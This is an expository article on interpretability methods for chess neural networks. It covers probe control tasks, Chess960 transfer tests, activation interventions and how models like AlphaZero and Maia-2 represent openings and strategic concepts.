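Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A probe on ELMo's second layer identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy, slightly below the first layer and barely above the 96.3% for an untrained version of the network. But the second layer's selectivity was 31.4 points, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Individual words were harder to recognise in the second layer, so the probe must have relied more on other information.

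#### A control task for the French

In chess, ECO codes could take the place of words. The French has 20 codes, so for the control a researcher would draw 20 at random from the whole list. The researcher would then train a probe to separate positions with those codes from the rest, using the same number of positions per code. These 20 openings would have little in common, so the probe would have to learn them one by one.

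With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Probe trained on | French | 20 random codes | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 96% | 84% | 12 points |
| Untrained network | 95% | 83% | 12 points |
| Trained network, layer 10 | 97% | 73% | 24 points |

The probe is only one point more accurate on the trained network than on the raw input. But random groups of openings are harder to learn from the trained network, while the French is not, which suggests the network moves French positions closer together and drops some details that distinguish individual lines. If the selectivity were 12 points in all three rows, the French would be easier to learn than a random group only because its positions already look alike on the board. The researcher should repeat the control with many random draws, since some groups of 20 codes will be easier to learn than others.

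*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks. It argues that random tags can create a trivial task unlike natural language, in which the best possible model just memorises the tags and guesses the most common one for new words. In chess, the same codes therefore have to appear in training and testing. If the researcher holds out a whole variation to test whether the probe generalises, the probe has no way to predict that variation's random label, so the control score is uninformative.

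A high control score may also reflect the model instead of the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that appeared highly selective by other measures reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a model's representations can't contain the information needed for a random task. A chess network must encode where every piece stands to choose legal moves, so its activations may identify individual variations very well. A high control score on such a network therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the probe is too powerful.

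A control can also assign random labels according to a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes language models' internal states at different points in a chain of reasoning. Earlier states succeed more often in its experiments, so a probe could score well by detecting how far along the chain a state is. One control gives all states at the same point a single random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same point. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another.

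One control for an opening probe would give each ply a random label, to measure how well the probe can tell how far a game has progressed. Another would shuffle the opening names among positions at the same ply, which would preserve any link between openings and ply but remove the link to the board. No published study appears to report such controls for named openings.

### Opening clusters in a two-dimensional plot

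The closest thing to a published input baseline for openings is a pair of plots by Koller and colleagues. They represented each of 3,627 positions from the ECO list both as a raw 1,216-bit bitmap and as the output of their trained encoder. They reduced both representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours close together, and coloured each point by its ECO letter.

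The raw bitmaps are fairly mixed, but Koller and colleagues describe "some separation" in the learned representations. Volumes B and C, the king-pawn openings, form a clear cluster in the middle, with some transpositions into the other groups. In another plot, made from the opening moves of ordinary games, the queen-pawn openings fill the top half and the king-pawn openings fill the bottom.

The plots suggest that positions near each other in the learned space are more likely to share a letter. They don't show that a classifier would do better in that space, and Koller and colleagues give no classifier score for openings. Points that overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate in the original 1,216. For example, a linear probe on the raw bitmaps can pick out any one of those 3,627 positions perfectly, however mixed the plot looks. Distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot are also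 unreliable, and the plot can change with the method's settings.

The raw bitmaps may look mixed partly because of how they record whose turn it is. If this takes up a whole 64-bit plane, as is usual, every ply changes all 64 bits of that plane. The Najdorf then differs from the position one ply earlier in 68 bits, but from the Dragon, a rival opening, in only eight. The learned representations also depend on whose turn it is, so Koller and colleagues mirrored every second position for their plot of ordinary games.

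Even a clear separation by letter would be modest evidence, because the main division is between king-pawn and queen-pawn openings. White's first move largely determines this division, and the positions of two white pawns often still show it several moves later. The encoder also doesn't play chess, and its training on sequences from 80,000 human games may lead it to place positions from the same opening close together.

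A simple neighbour count would make the comparison much more informative. For each position, a researcher could find the ten nearest positions with the same side to move, using all the dimensions of each representation, and count how many share its opening family. Training a linear probe on each representation and testing it on unseen variations would then show whether the encoder makes the families easier to decode.

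### Probe scores and playing strength

A probe can beat a baseline on a concept that doesn't matter to the model's play. Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), tested how well probe scores predict a concept's importance. They studied the small neural network that Stockfish 15.1 uses to evaluate positions, and compared a linear probe, a set of decision trees and a neural network with two hidden layers. They trained each probe on a million positions from Lichess games.

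To measure how important a concept was, they retrained Stockfish's network without any positions that contained it. The new version played 9,000 games against the normal one. Removing positions in which only one side had a queen lowered the engine's rating by 31.6 Elo points. The drop was 21.7 points for positions in which only one side had a pair of bishops and 10.0 for those in which only one side had a pair of knights. Removing positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares, a concept chosen to be irrelevant, lowered the rating by 1.8 points, which was within the margin of error.

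Pálsson and Björnsson then calculated how closely the probe scores for six concepts correlated with these losses:

| Measure | Linear probe | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the normal network | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Gain over a network trained without the concept | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Gain over an untrained network | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, although the bishop pair mattered about twice as much. Subtracting the untrained network's score didn't help predict importance, and Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that this baseline wasn't useful in their setting. Its usual purpose, though, is to show whether training made a concept easier to decode. Six concepts are too few to rank the measures with confidence. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.2 to 0.97 for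 a correlation of 0.73, and about 0.4 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.92.

In a separate experiment, a network learned to compress a chessboard from 768 bits to 32 numbers and reconstruct it almost perfectly. During training, a linear probe became worse at detecting from the 32 numbers whether White's queen was on d1, which is a single bit in the input, even though the reconstructed board showed this correctly. A linear probe can therefore fail to find an opening in a layer that still contains all the information needed to name it.

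A demanding but informative control for openings would be to train two copies of a small chess network, one of them without any Najdorf games, and run the same Najdorf probe on both. The probe would probably still do well on the copy trained without them, because any competent network has to represent the pawns on a6 and d6. The difference between the two scores would estimate how much easier the opening is to decode after training on Najdorf games.

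## Do concept probes work on positions unlike their training examples?

In the main experiment on this question, probes kept most of their accuracy on unfamiliar positions. Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on ordinary chess positions and tested them on Chess960, in which the back-rank pieces start in a random order. Accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points on average. They conclude that the chess model relies on memorised patterns, but other explanations fit the results at least as well.

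A transfer test like this is stricter than a held-out split, which uses new positions of the same kind. Suppose most knight outposts in a dataset (advanced squares where enemy pawns can't drive the knight away) are on d5. A random split puts such positions in both the training and test sets, so a probe can score well just by detecting a knight on d5. That shortcut fails on a test set where the outposts are on other squares.

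A high transfer score rules out any shortcut that doesn't work in the new setting. A low score is harder to interpret, because the probe, the model or the labels may be at fault. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes how researchers increasingly test language models on Chess960 and other altered positions, because a skill that carries over to them is less likely to come from memorisation.

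### Six themes in ordinary chess and Chess960

Lomasov and colleagues probed the 270-million-parameter searchless transformer for six themes from the Strategic Test Suite. They also built a dataset of 240 Chess960 positions from high-level games, 40 per theme. Experts rated above 2200 annotated the positions, which had to show their theme clearly and be about as complex as those in the test suite.

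They used three kinds of probe:

- **Concept vectors** adapt the ranking method that Schut and colleagues used on AlphaZero.
- **Logistic regression** is the standard linear probe.
- **A small neural network** reads the activations for all 79 symbols in the model's input.

The two linear probes read the activations for only one symbol, which represents the move that the model chose.

As with AlphaZero, the printed formula for the concept vectors lacks a margin, so a vector of zeros would minimise it.

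Each probe went through four scenarios: training and testing on ordinary chess, training on ordinary chess and testing on Chess960, training and testing on both combined, and training and testing on Chess960 alone. The concept vectors had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Theme | Ordinary only | Ordinary to Chess960 | Combined | Chess960 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.68 | 74.59 | 86.92 | 76.46 |
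| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.60 | 75.83 | 83.85 | 68.65 |
| Knight outposts | 83.60 | 72.36 | 82.18 | 72.49 |
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.29 | 76.53 | 82.71 | 74.20 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.33 | 71.25 | 78.32 | 65.61 |
| Centre control | 77.19 | 72.91 | 82.81 | 74.60 |

Lomasov and colleagues summarise the drop from the first column to the second as 10–20%. Three probes and six themes give 18 drops, which range from 1.45 to 11.68 percentage points. Only four reach 10 points. As a share of the original score, ten reach 10%, but the largest is about 15%.

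The concept vectors averaged 82.1% on ordinary positions and 73.9% on Chess960 positions. If guessing scores 50%, their advantage over guessing shrank by about a quarter. Logistic regression fell from 76.5% to 69.3%, and the neural network fell from 62.5% to 55.1%.

We can learn little about the chess model from the neural network's low scores. In principle, this probe could ignore every symbol except the move and reproduce the logistic regression exactly. It did much worse than the regression even on ordinary chess, probably because of the small number of examples or the penalty on large weights.

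### Accuracy in deeper layers

Lomasov and colleagues probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. Logistic regression was about 70–85% accurate in the two early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15. The other probes also became less accurate. In the transfer scenario, the accuracy of the concept vector for pawn play in the centre fell from 75% at layer 2 to below 50% at layer 15.

They interpret the decline as a drift from human concepts toward "alien" ones that help the model play. But the linear probes read the symbol that the model uses to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after the move, sorted into 128 bins, as Ruoss and colleagues describe. Early layers may need to represent which piece moves and where, but later layers can drop this information, as AlphaZero seems to do with threats, and keep mainly the evaluation.

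The themes could still be decodable elsewhere in layer 15, for example from the activations for the board's squares. The neural network took those activations as input and its accuracy also declined, but it was too inaccurate to rule this out. Separate linear probes on the square symbols would be a better test.

### Does the drop show memorisation?

The model probably did not memorise the test positions. Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7% of positions from a new set of games also appeared in the training data, mostly positions from the very start of the game. The test suite's positions come from later in the game, when exact repetitions are rare. Ruoss and colleagues also removed duplicates before training, so even common opening positions appeared only a handful of times in training.

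Memorisation would therefore have to mean reliance on typical configurations. This fits the drop in all 18 comparisons. It also fits the low scores of probes trained on Chess960 alone, since no probe can find a theme that the model doesn't represent in those positions. Lomasov and colleagues give particular weight to the result for centre control because the centre is the same four squares in both forms of chess, but that theme had the smallest drop for all three probes.

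#### Chess960 is unfamiliar to the model

The model learned from ordinary games, so its activations may be less reliable on Chess960 positions for reasons unrelated to these themes. Evidence from actual play is mixed. Ruoss and colleagues report that Elo against bots fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960, but they tested their 9-million-parameter model, not the much larger one that Lomasov and colleagues probed.

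In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained another 270-million-parameter model on almost the same positions. Their model predicts the best move directly, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal one. In Chess960 games, 99.36% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.92% in ordinary games. Its Lichess rating was 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in ordinary chess.

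Against weakened versions of Stockfish, the same model did much worse in Chess960 than in ordinary chess. It finished 115 points above Stockfish's level 2 in an ordinary tournament but 124 points below it in a Chess960 tournament. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this weakness doesn't show in the Lichess ratings because human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and openings, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move the same way in both games.

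These results suggest that a model's knowledge of the rules carries over well to unfamiliar positions, and its knowledge of strategy carries over partly. One would expect a moderate drop in probe accuracy from such a model, even if it represents outposts as well as anything else. Researchers could check this by probing for simple facts, such as whether a knight stands on d5. If accuracy on these falls just as much, the problem isn't specific to strategic concepts.

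#### The labels may mean different things

The Strategic Test Suite draws on games from engine-testing groups. For the theme of advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn, Swaminathan and Corbit (2010), in *STS [9.0]*, narrowed about 200 candidate positions to 100. The Chess960 positions came from different games and annotators, so the two datasets may differ in more than the starting position.

Knight outposts are the clearest case. The test suite's page, *3 knight outposts* (2009), includes moves that bring a knight to the centre or back to start a new route. Lomasov and colleagues define an outpost more narrowly, as a knight deep in the opponent's position, supported by pawns. A probe trained on the first definition should lose accuracy on the second, even in ordinary chess. Outposts did have the largest drop for both linear probes.

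Probes trained and tested on Chess960 also did poorly. Different definitions can't explain this, because the same experts labelled both the training and test positions, but the probes also had much less training data. With five-fold cross-validation, each had about 32 positive examples, compared with about 80 in ordinary chess. Repeating the ordinary chess experiment with only 40 positions per theme would show how much this matters.

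#### The probe may be reading the move

Each label in the test suite describes the position's best move. For centre control, that move puts a piece in the centre and is never a pawn move, according to the suite's page *12 center control* (2010). The linear probes read the activations for the move the model chose. If the model finds the best move, a probe could recognise many "knight outpost" positions just by detecting that a knight moves.

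This would work only when the model chooses a move that fits the theme. In *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, the blogger jomega gave Stockfish 14 three seconds per position, and it missed the listed best move in 220 of the 1,500. The searchless transformer probably misses more. But the transformer doesn't have to find the exact move, since any knight move would give the probe the same clue.

The clue should be weaker in Chess960, because the experts chose positions that showed a theme, and the best move may be unrelated to that theme. In a position with a strong outpost, for example, it may be a rook move on the other side of the board. The model may also choose worse moves in Chess960. This explanation fits the drop in transfer, the low scores on Chess960 alone and the decline in deeper layers, where the model may no longer need to represent which piece moved.

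The obvious control is a probe that receives only the chosen move and the type of piece moved. Lomasov and colleagues report neither this baseline nor one that uses the raw board. Until someone runs the move-and-piece control, even the 83.60% for outposts in ordinary chess is weak evidence that the model represents outposts.

#### Small samples and the combined data

With 40 positions per theme, luck could account for several points. If each Chess960 test used 40 positive and 40 negative examples, a score of 72% would have a standard error of

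√(0.72 × 0.28 / 80) ≈ 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would extend about 10 points in each direction, so the 4.28-point drop for centre control could easily be chance. It is much less likely that all 18 drops are, although the three probes used the same positions and their results are not independent.

The combined scenario suggests that part of the problem lies with the probes. The concept vectors averaged 82.8% on the combined data, in which ordinary positions outnumber Chess960 positions by 600 to 240. If their accuracy on the ordinary positions stayed at 82.1%, and the test data had the same mixture, their accuracy on Chess960 would be

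(7 × 82.8 − 5 × 82.1) / 2 ≈ 84.5%.

That would be higher than the accuracy on ordinary chess positions and more than 10 points above the transfer score. The extra training data may also have improved accuracy on ordinary positions, but that accuracy would have had to rise to about 86% for accuracy on Chess960 to have stayed at 73.9%.

For concept vectors, a single direction may therefore work well on both ordinary chess and Chess960 if the training data includes both. If so, the vectors trained only on ordinary chess relied on features that happened to accompany the themes there, and the probe, rather than the chess model, overfit to typical configurations. The evidence is much weaker for logistic regression, where the same calculation gives only about 73% on Chess960, compared with 69.3% in transfer. Separate scores for the two kinds of position would make these estimates unnecessary.

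### Transfer tests for openings

Researchers can't test an opening probe on Chess960, because an opening's name refers to moves from the normal starting position. A Chess960 game can begin 1.e4 e6, but Black's light-squared bishop might not start on c8, where the pawn on e6 would shut it in. Calling the position a French Defence would define the opening by its pawn moves alone.

Researchers could also test a probe for opening names on the same position reached by a different order of moves, or on a different position with the same pawn structure. No published study appears to have done either.

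#### The same position by another route

If a model receives earlier moves or positions, transpositions can test whether a probe transfers to new move orders. For example, the Queen's Gambit Declined position after 1.d4 d5 2.c4 e6 3.Nf3 Nf6 can also arise from 1.Nf3 d5 2.d4 Nf6 3.c4 e6. A researcher could train a probe on games that begin with 1.d4 and test it on games that begin with 1.Nf3, giving each position the same label however it arose. Each set would need negative examples with the same first move as its positive examples, or the probe could succeed or fail because of that move alone.

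This test is informative only if the model's input includes some of the game's history. Without it, the two move orders give identical activations and the probe passes automatically. Monroe and colleagues note that ALLIE, another chess transformer, receives the sequence of moves, while their own design takes the current position and an adjustable number of earlier ones. When part of the history is missing, their design repeats the earliest available position, so a researcher could also compare a position's real history with an empty one.

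In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested whether a chess transformer's activations depend on the moves that led to a position. They wanted to know whether the same edit to the activations would work whenever that position arises. Their 12-layer model learned to predict moves from 94 million Lichess games. It receives only the starting and ending square of each move, not the board, and chooses a legal move 99.9% of the time.

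They took 200,000 move sequences, grouped those that led to the same arrangement of pieces, and kept groups with at least ten different sequences. They then measured how closely the final activations within a group pointed in the same direction (their cosine similarity, which is at most 1). Davis and colleagues subtracted the average similarity of activations from the model's games in general:

| Layer | Extra similarity for the same board | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
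|---|---|---|
| 0 (input symbols) | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 6.37 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 7.60 |

The effect size is the extra similarity divided by the standard deviation of the similarity between random pairs. In each layer, none of 1,000 random resamplings produced a result as large.

Davis and colleagues conclude that the activations are path independent. They found that when different move sequences reach the same board, the activations are much more similar than expected by chance, and the similarity increases in deeper layers. These boards probably come mostly from the opening, where many games overlap, so the result covers the part of the game that matters for opening names.

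But similar activations can still encode the move order that led to a position. Suppose one move order gives the activations (3, 1) and another gives (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8, yet a linear probe can tell them apart every time from the second number. A probe for opening names could therefore still use the move order in this model. Training a probe to predict the move order for a fixed position would test this.

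Random pairs are also an easy comparison, since they usually come from very different positions. A harder comparison would use boards that differ by a single move, such as the Najdorf and the Dragon. If the model's representations of the Najdorf reached by two routes are no more alike than those of a Najdorf and a Dragon, the model keeps about as much information about the route as about the difference between the two openings. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for reconstructing boards from moves, cites related evidence that a model can predict well and still have an inconsistent internal representation of the board.

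Grouping by the arrangement of pieces also ignores castling rights. Two move sequences can reach the same board even if a player moved the king and brought it back in only one of them. The activations should then differ, because that player can castle only in the other game.

#### Move orders that the model has never seen

In the Queen's Gambit test, the 1.Nf3 move order is new to the probe but not to the model, which trained on many games that began that way. A stricter test would keep those games out of the model's training data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a precedent with Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers withheld from training every game that began with one move, about a quarter of the game tree, and the model still produced legal moves in those games.

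In a chess version, researchers would train a small model on move sequences, leaving out all games that begin 1.Nf3, then give it a game that begins 1.Nf3 and transposes to the Queen's Gambit. If a probe trained on 1.d4 games still recognises the opening, memorised opening sequences can't be the explanation, and the model must have connected the new moves to something it learned from other games, most likely the positions of the pieces. If the probe fails, the unfamiliar first move could have disrupted the model's activations, so the researchers should also check whether a probe can still locate the pieces.

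#### The same pawns under another name

A model that receives only the current position needs a different test. In the French Advance Variation, 1.e4 e6 2.d4 d5 3.e5 c5, White has pawns on d4 and e5, and Black has pawns on c5, d5 and e6. The Caro-Kann can produce the same pawn structure after 1.e4 c6 2.d4 d5 3.e5 Bf5 4.Nf3 e6 5.Be2 c5. Black has taken two moves to bring the c-pawn to c5, but the light-squared bishop is on f5 instead of on c8, behind the pawns.

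Suppose a researcher trains a French probe without such Caro-Kann positions among its negatives, then tests it on them. If the probe classifies them as French, it has probably learned the pawn structure. If it rejects them, it may be using the bishop's position, which many players would consider an essential difference between the two openings. Moving the bishop from f5 back to c8 would distinguish these possibilities, but it would also change which side's pieces are better developed.

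A researcher could make a similar comparison within the French by training a probe on the first ten moves and testing it at move 25, separately for games in which the centre is still locked and games in which the players have exchanged the central pawns. A higher score in the first group would suggest that the probe detects the pawn structure. The researcher should run the same test on the raw-board baseline, because a French structure has the same pawns on the same squares at move 25 as at move 10.

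## Does the model use the concept when it chooses a move?

A probe can detect the French Defense in a layer's activations even if later layers don't use that information. Suppose a layer has two activations, and a French Defense probe uses only the first. If the next layer gives the first activation a weight of zero, the probe can be right every time without the information affecting a move.

A chess network can carry information that doesn't affect its moves. AlphaZero and Leela choose moves and evaluate positions with mostly the same layers, so some of the information in those layers may affect only the evaluation. An opening can also be identified largely from where the pieces are, which any competent model has to represent. A probe may therefore identify the French Defense by combining the pieces' locations, even if the model only uses each location separately.

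Later layers can also override earlier ones. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes puzzles in which Leela's earlier layers favour the correct move but its later layers discard it.

### Changing the activations

An intervention tests use directly. The researcher runs the model on a position up to a chosen layer, changes that layer's activations, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and compares the new move probabilities with the original ones. If d is a concept direction of length 1 and z the original activations, the two basic changes are:

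- Adding the concept: z′ = z + s · d, where s is the size of the push.
- Removing the concept: z′ = z − (z · d) d, which leaves nothing along d.

With z = (3, 1) and d = (1, 0), adding the concept with s = 2 gives (5, 1), and removing it gives (0, 1).

If pushing the activations along the concept's direction doesn't change the model's moves, the model probably doesn't use that direction at that layer, although it may use the same information in another form. If the moves do change, something other than the concept may be the cause. McGrath and colleagues warn that changing a network's activations may push them far outside their normal range, so that later layers produce incoherent results. A researcher therefore needs to compare the push with equally large pushes in other directions, and to predict which moves should change.

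### Amplifying concepts in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tested whether strengthening a concept in AlphaZero's activations helps it solve puzzles about that concept. They replaced the activations z with

z̃ = (1 − α) z + αβ (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) v,

where v is the concept vector and ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The fraction ‖z‖ / ‖v‖ gives v the same length as z. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original to replace, and β scales what replaces it.

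For example, let z = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 2), which has length 2. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the result is (1.5, 2) + (0, 2.5) = (1.5, 4.5). Schut and colleagues found that β = 0.01 worked best overall. With that value and the same α, the result is (1.5, 2.025).

The puzzles came from the Strategic Test Suite, which lists the moves that solve each one. Schut and colleagues counted how often the network's top move, without search, was among the solutions, both with and without amplification. They reported the relative change, so an increase from 50 solved puzzles to 55 would count as 10%. They amplified concepts in layers 18 and 19, before the network splits into separate parts for moves and evaluation, and in layer 23, which is in the part for moves.

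Amplifying the vectors could improve AlphaZero's results, and vectors with higher held-out scores improved them more. This is evidence that the vectors affect AlphaZero's moves, and that a vector's held-out score is some indication of how well it captures the theme.

But with β = 0.01, the formula mostly shrinks the original activations. At α = 0.5, it halves them and adds a vector only 1% as long as the halved activations. An informative control would shrink the activations by the same amount without adding v. Another would apply each vector to the puzzles of every other theme. If the vector for knight outposts helped just as much on puzzles about pawn advances, it would be improving AlphaZero's play in general.

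Schut and colleagues report this test only for the Strategic Test Suite, not for openings. Openings would be harder to score, because an opening position usually has several good moves and no listed solution. The opening vectors in their study also separate AlphaZero's preferred continuations from inferior ones, so amplifying the French vector might just make AlphaZero play better. Amplification would show that AlphaZero uses the French as a category only if its moves became more typical of the French.

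### Editing the board inside a move predictor

Davis and colleagues intervened on their transformer, which receives only moves, to change its internal representation of where the pieces are. They trained linear probes to predict the contents of every square, which gave them a direction for each combination of piece and square. To remove a white pawn from e4, for instance, they subtracted the direction for "white pawn on e4" from the activations.

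In each test, they removed the piece on the square that the model was about to choose. They then added up the probability that the model gave to moves that would be legal on the edited board:

| Edit | Average probability on moves legal on the edited board |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Directions from sparse autoencoders | about 41% |
| Directions from linear probes | 88.8% |

Davis and colleagues call the 88% and 41% success rates, but these figures are average probabilities, not the share of edits that worked. The model gives about 60% of its probability to its favourite move on average. Removing the piece makes that move illegal but leaves most others legal, so the model scores 41.0% even without an edit. The edits based on sparse autoencoders therefore achieved almost nothing. Davis and colleagues suggest that autoencoders, which learn without labels, split the activations into parts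 that don't match individual pieces and squares.

The linear probes' directions affect the model's output. The model's top choice stayed the same 0.05% of the time with the probe's direction, compared with 98.75% with a random vector of the same length. Davis and colleagues also tried adding the model's own activations from three plies later in the game. The edited model put only 62.0% of its probability on moves legal in the later position, so activations from a real position don't necessarily make a good edit.

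The 88.8% doesn't prove that the model updated its whole representation of the board. An edit that only stopped it from choosing one square would also score well, since most of its other moves are still legal. A stricter test would use moves that become legal only when the piece is gone, such as a bishop move along a newly opened diagonal.

One of their examples comes closer to this, and it involves an opening. After 1.e4 d5, the Scandinavian Defence, the model gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing the pawn on d5. Davis and colleagues then edited Black's pawns to stand on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7. This blocks White's e-pawn, and the model almost stopped predicting moves by it, although the edit hadn't touched that pawn. The model therefore uses the locations of Black's pawns to determine what White can play.

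The edited board is the position after 1.e4 e5. White's standard move there is 2.Nf3, but the edited model gave 76% of its probability to moving the d-pawn. That move is legal but isn't the usual play for the new opening, possibly because traces of the original moves remained elsewhere in the activations. An opening experiment therefore has to measure how the model distributes probability among the legal moves.

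### Pins and a placebo direction

Random vectors are a weak control. In a 1,024-dimensional activation space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the model uses, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√1024 ≈ 0.03. If a concept vector has a larger effect than a random one, this shows that the model is sensitive to that direction, but not that the direction represents the intended concept.

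*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) used a stronger control to study absolute pins in the 270-million-parameter searchless transformer. In an absolute pin, a piece can't legally move because it shields its own king from an enemy bishop, rook or queen. A linear probe detected pins well above three baselines: the raw board, an untrained copy of the model and random labels. By probing standards, this is good evidence that the model makes pins easier to decode.

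The intervention used a mean difference, the average activation over positions with a pin minus the average over positions without one. Adding this direction to the activations changed the model's predictions of who would win, which at first suggested that the model uses pins to evaluate positions.

Two further tests weakened that reading. In one, the researchers made a placebo direction for a broader concept, in which a king lies on the same line as an enemy bishop, rook or queen. Every absolute pin has this geometry, but so do many positions without one, for example when two pieces stand in between. A push along the placebo direction had a larger effect than a push of the same size along the pin direction. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, so the placebo's effect didn't come from pushing along the pin direction as well.

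The other test checked whether the pushes changed the recommended move. The searchless transformer sorts the winning chances after a move into 128 ranges, each about 0.8 percentage points wide. The pushes often changed which range was most likely, but they rarely changed the recommended move. Suppose the model estimates White's chances as 60% after one move and 55% after another. A push that raises them to 62% and 57% changes both predicted ranges, but the model still recommends the first move.

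The probe was most accurate at one layer, and the intervention had its largest effect at another. The same was true of the model's 9-million-parameter version. Researchers who pick a layer for an intervention because a probe does well there may therefore pick the wrong one.

None of this shows that the model ignores pins, since it may represent them in several ways and a pin often doesn't affect which move is best. But the effect on the evaluation no longer supports the claim that the model uses this direction as a concept of pins. An opening experiment could easily have the same problem. A push toward the French might lower the estimate of Black's chances only because Black scores slightly worse in the French than in the comparison openings.

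### The same information at different skill levels

Jiao and colleagues studied the difference between the information Maia-2 encodes and the information it uses to choose a move. Maia-2 predicts human moves at a given rating. They collected more than a million positions in which it blunders at the lowest rating setting but chooses the engine's best move at some higher setting and every setting above it. The position and the model's weights stay the same, so only the rating setting can explain the change.

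Probes of Maia-2 for 172 concepts were about 96% accurate at every skill setting. Probes trained at one setting also worked well at the others, which suggests that Maia-2 stores the information in largely the same directions at each setting. But in these positions it found the best move only 14.4% of the time at settings below 1200, compared with 89.4% at settings from 1800 to 1999. Its weaker play at low settings therefore doesn't come from a loss of information about these concepts.

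Jiao and colleagues tried two ways to recover the better moves. In one, they retrained only the output layer, which turns Maia-2's final activations into move probabilities, producing a separate version for each of 71 concepts. In the other, they left the output layer unchanged and steered the activations with a sparse autoencoder, amplifying the features most closely associated with the concept.

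| Change to Maia-2 | Best move found, settings below 1200 | Moves that ignore the concept | Blunders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 93.7% | 52.5% |
| Random features amplified | 16.3% | 83.8% | 47.3% |
| Concept features amplified | 42.7% | 48.6% | 32.1% |
| Output layer retrained | 82.8% | 4.1% | 8.0% |

The last two columns cover all settings at which Maia-2 originally missed the best move. A move "ignores" the concept of a threat to a piece, for example, if it neither moves nor defends that piece.

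The retrained output layer has the most impressive score, but it is similar to a probe trained to predict the best move. Its score shows that the activations contain enough information to find the move even at low settings, whether or not the original output layer uses that information. Training on activations from only the highest setting worked almost as well, scoring 80.0% in the lowest band. The new layers were also specialised. When Jiao and colleagues tested them on other concepts, they did worse on average than the original Maia-2 in every band above the lowest.

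Steering is the better test of use because the original output layer still chooses the move. Amplifying a concept's features made Maia-2 respond to the concept far more often than amplifying random features, while the accuracy of the existing probes changed by only 0.86 percentage points on average. The features can evidently influence Maia-2's moves, but at low settings they normally influence them too little.

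However, the comparison with random features doesn't rule out a general improvement in play. Jiao and colleagues chose the features using the concept labels, but those features might still promote strong moves of any kind. Amplifying the features of a different concept would be a stricter control, similar to the placebo in the pin study.

Their experiment was also easier to check than one on openings would be. A threatened piece calls for a particular kind of response, so a program can check whether the model's move deals with the threat. A position from the French Defense doesn't call for any one move, so researchers have to decide in advance which responses count as typical of the opening.

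### What opening play can show

A model's choice of openings provides separate evidence without probes or interventions. McGrath and colleagues tracked AlphaZero's opening preferences through training and compared them with those of human players since the fifteenth century.

Their main example is the Ruy Lopez, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. Black's traditional reply is 3...a6, and 3...Nf6 is the Berlin Defence. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. After a million training steps, the network gave these probabilities to Black's replies before any search:

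| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Two AlphaZero runs settled on the Berlin and two on 3...a6. McGrath and colleagues don't find this surprising, since opening theorists consider the two moves about equally good. Human players long thought the Berlin slightly worse for Black, until Vladimir Kramnik championed it at the top level and it became fashionable. The AlphaZero runs that preferred the Berlin did so much sooner, shortly after mastering the basics of the game.

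The variety of first moves also developed differently, rising over time in human games and falling as AlphaZero trained. McGrath and colleagues measured it in bits, where 0 means always playing the same move and 4.32 means choosing evenly among all 20. Human games from 1400 to 1800 measured 0.33, because almost everyone opened with 1.e4, and the figure had risen to 1.87 by the end of the twentieth century. AlphaZero started at 4.32 and fell to between 2.76 and 3.02 in three runs. Its final figure is higher than the human one partly because its training games included deliberate randomness.

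AlphaZero discovered most standard openings between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. In that time, the combined probability of the replies 1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6 to 1.e4 rose from 20% to 80%. Many human concepts became decodable at around 32,000 steps, but the timing alone can't show that AlphaZero used those concepts to choose its openings, because almost everything about the network was improving then.

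#### Playing an opening without a category for it

A program can play an opening well without having a category for it. For example, a simple opening book is a table that lists a move for each of thousands of positions. A program that uses it can play 20 plies of perfect French Defence theory, although the table contains no names and nothing that connects one French position with another.

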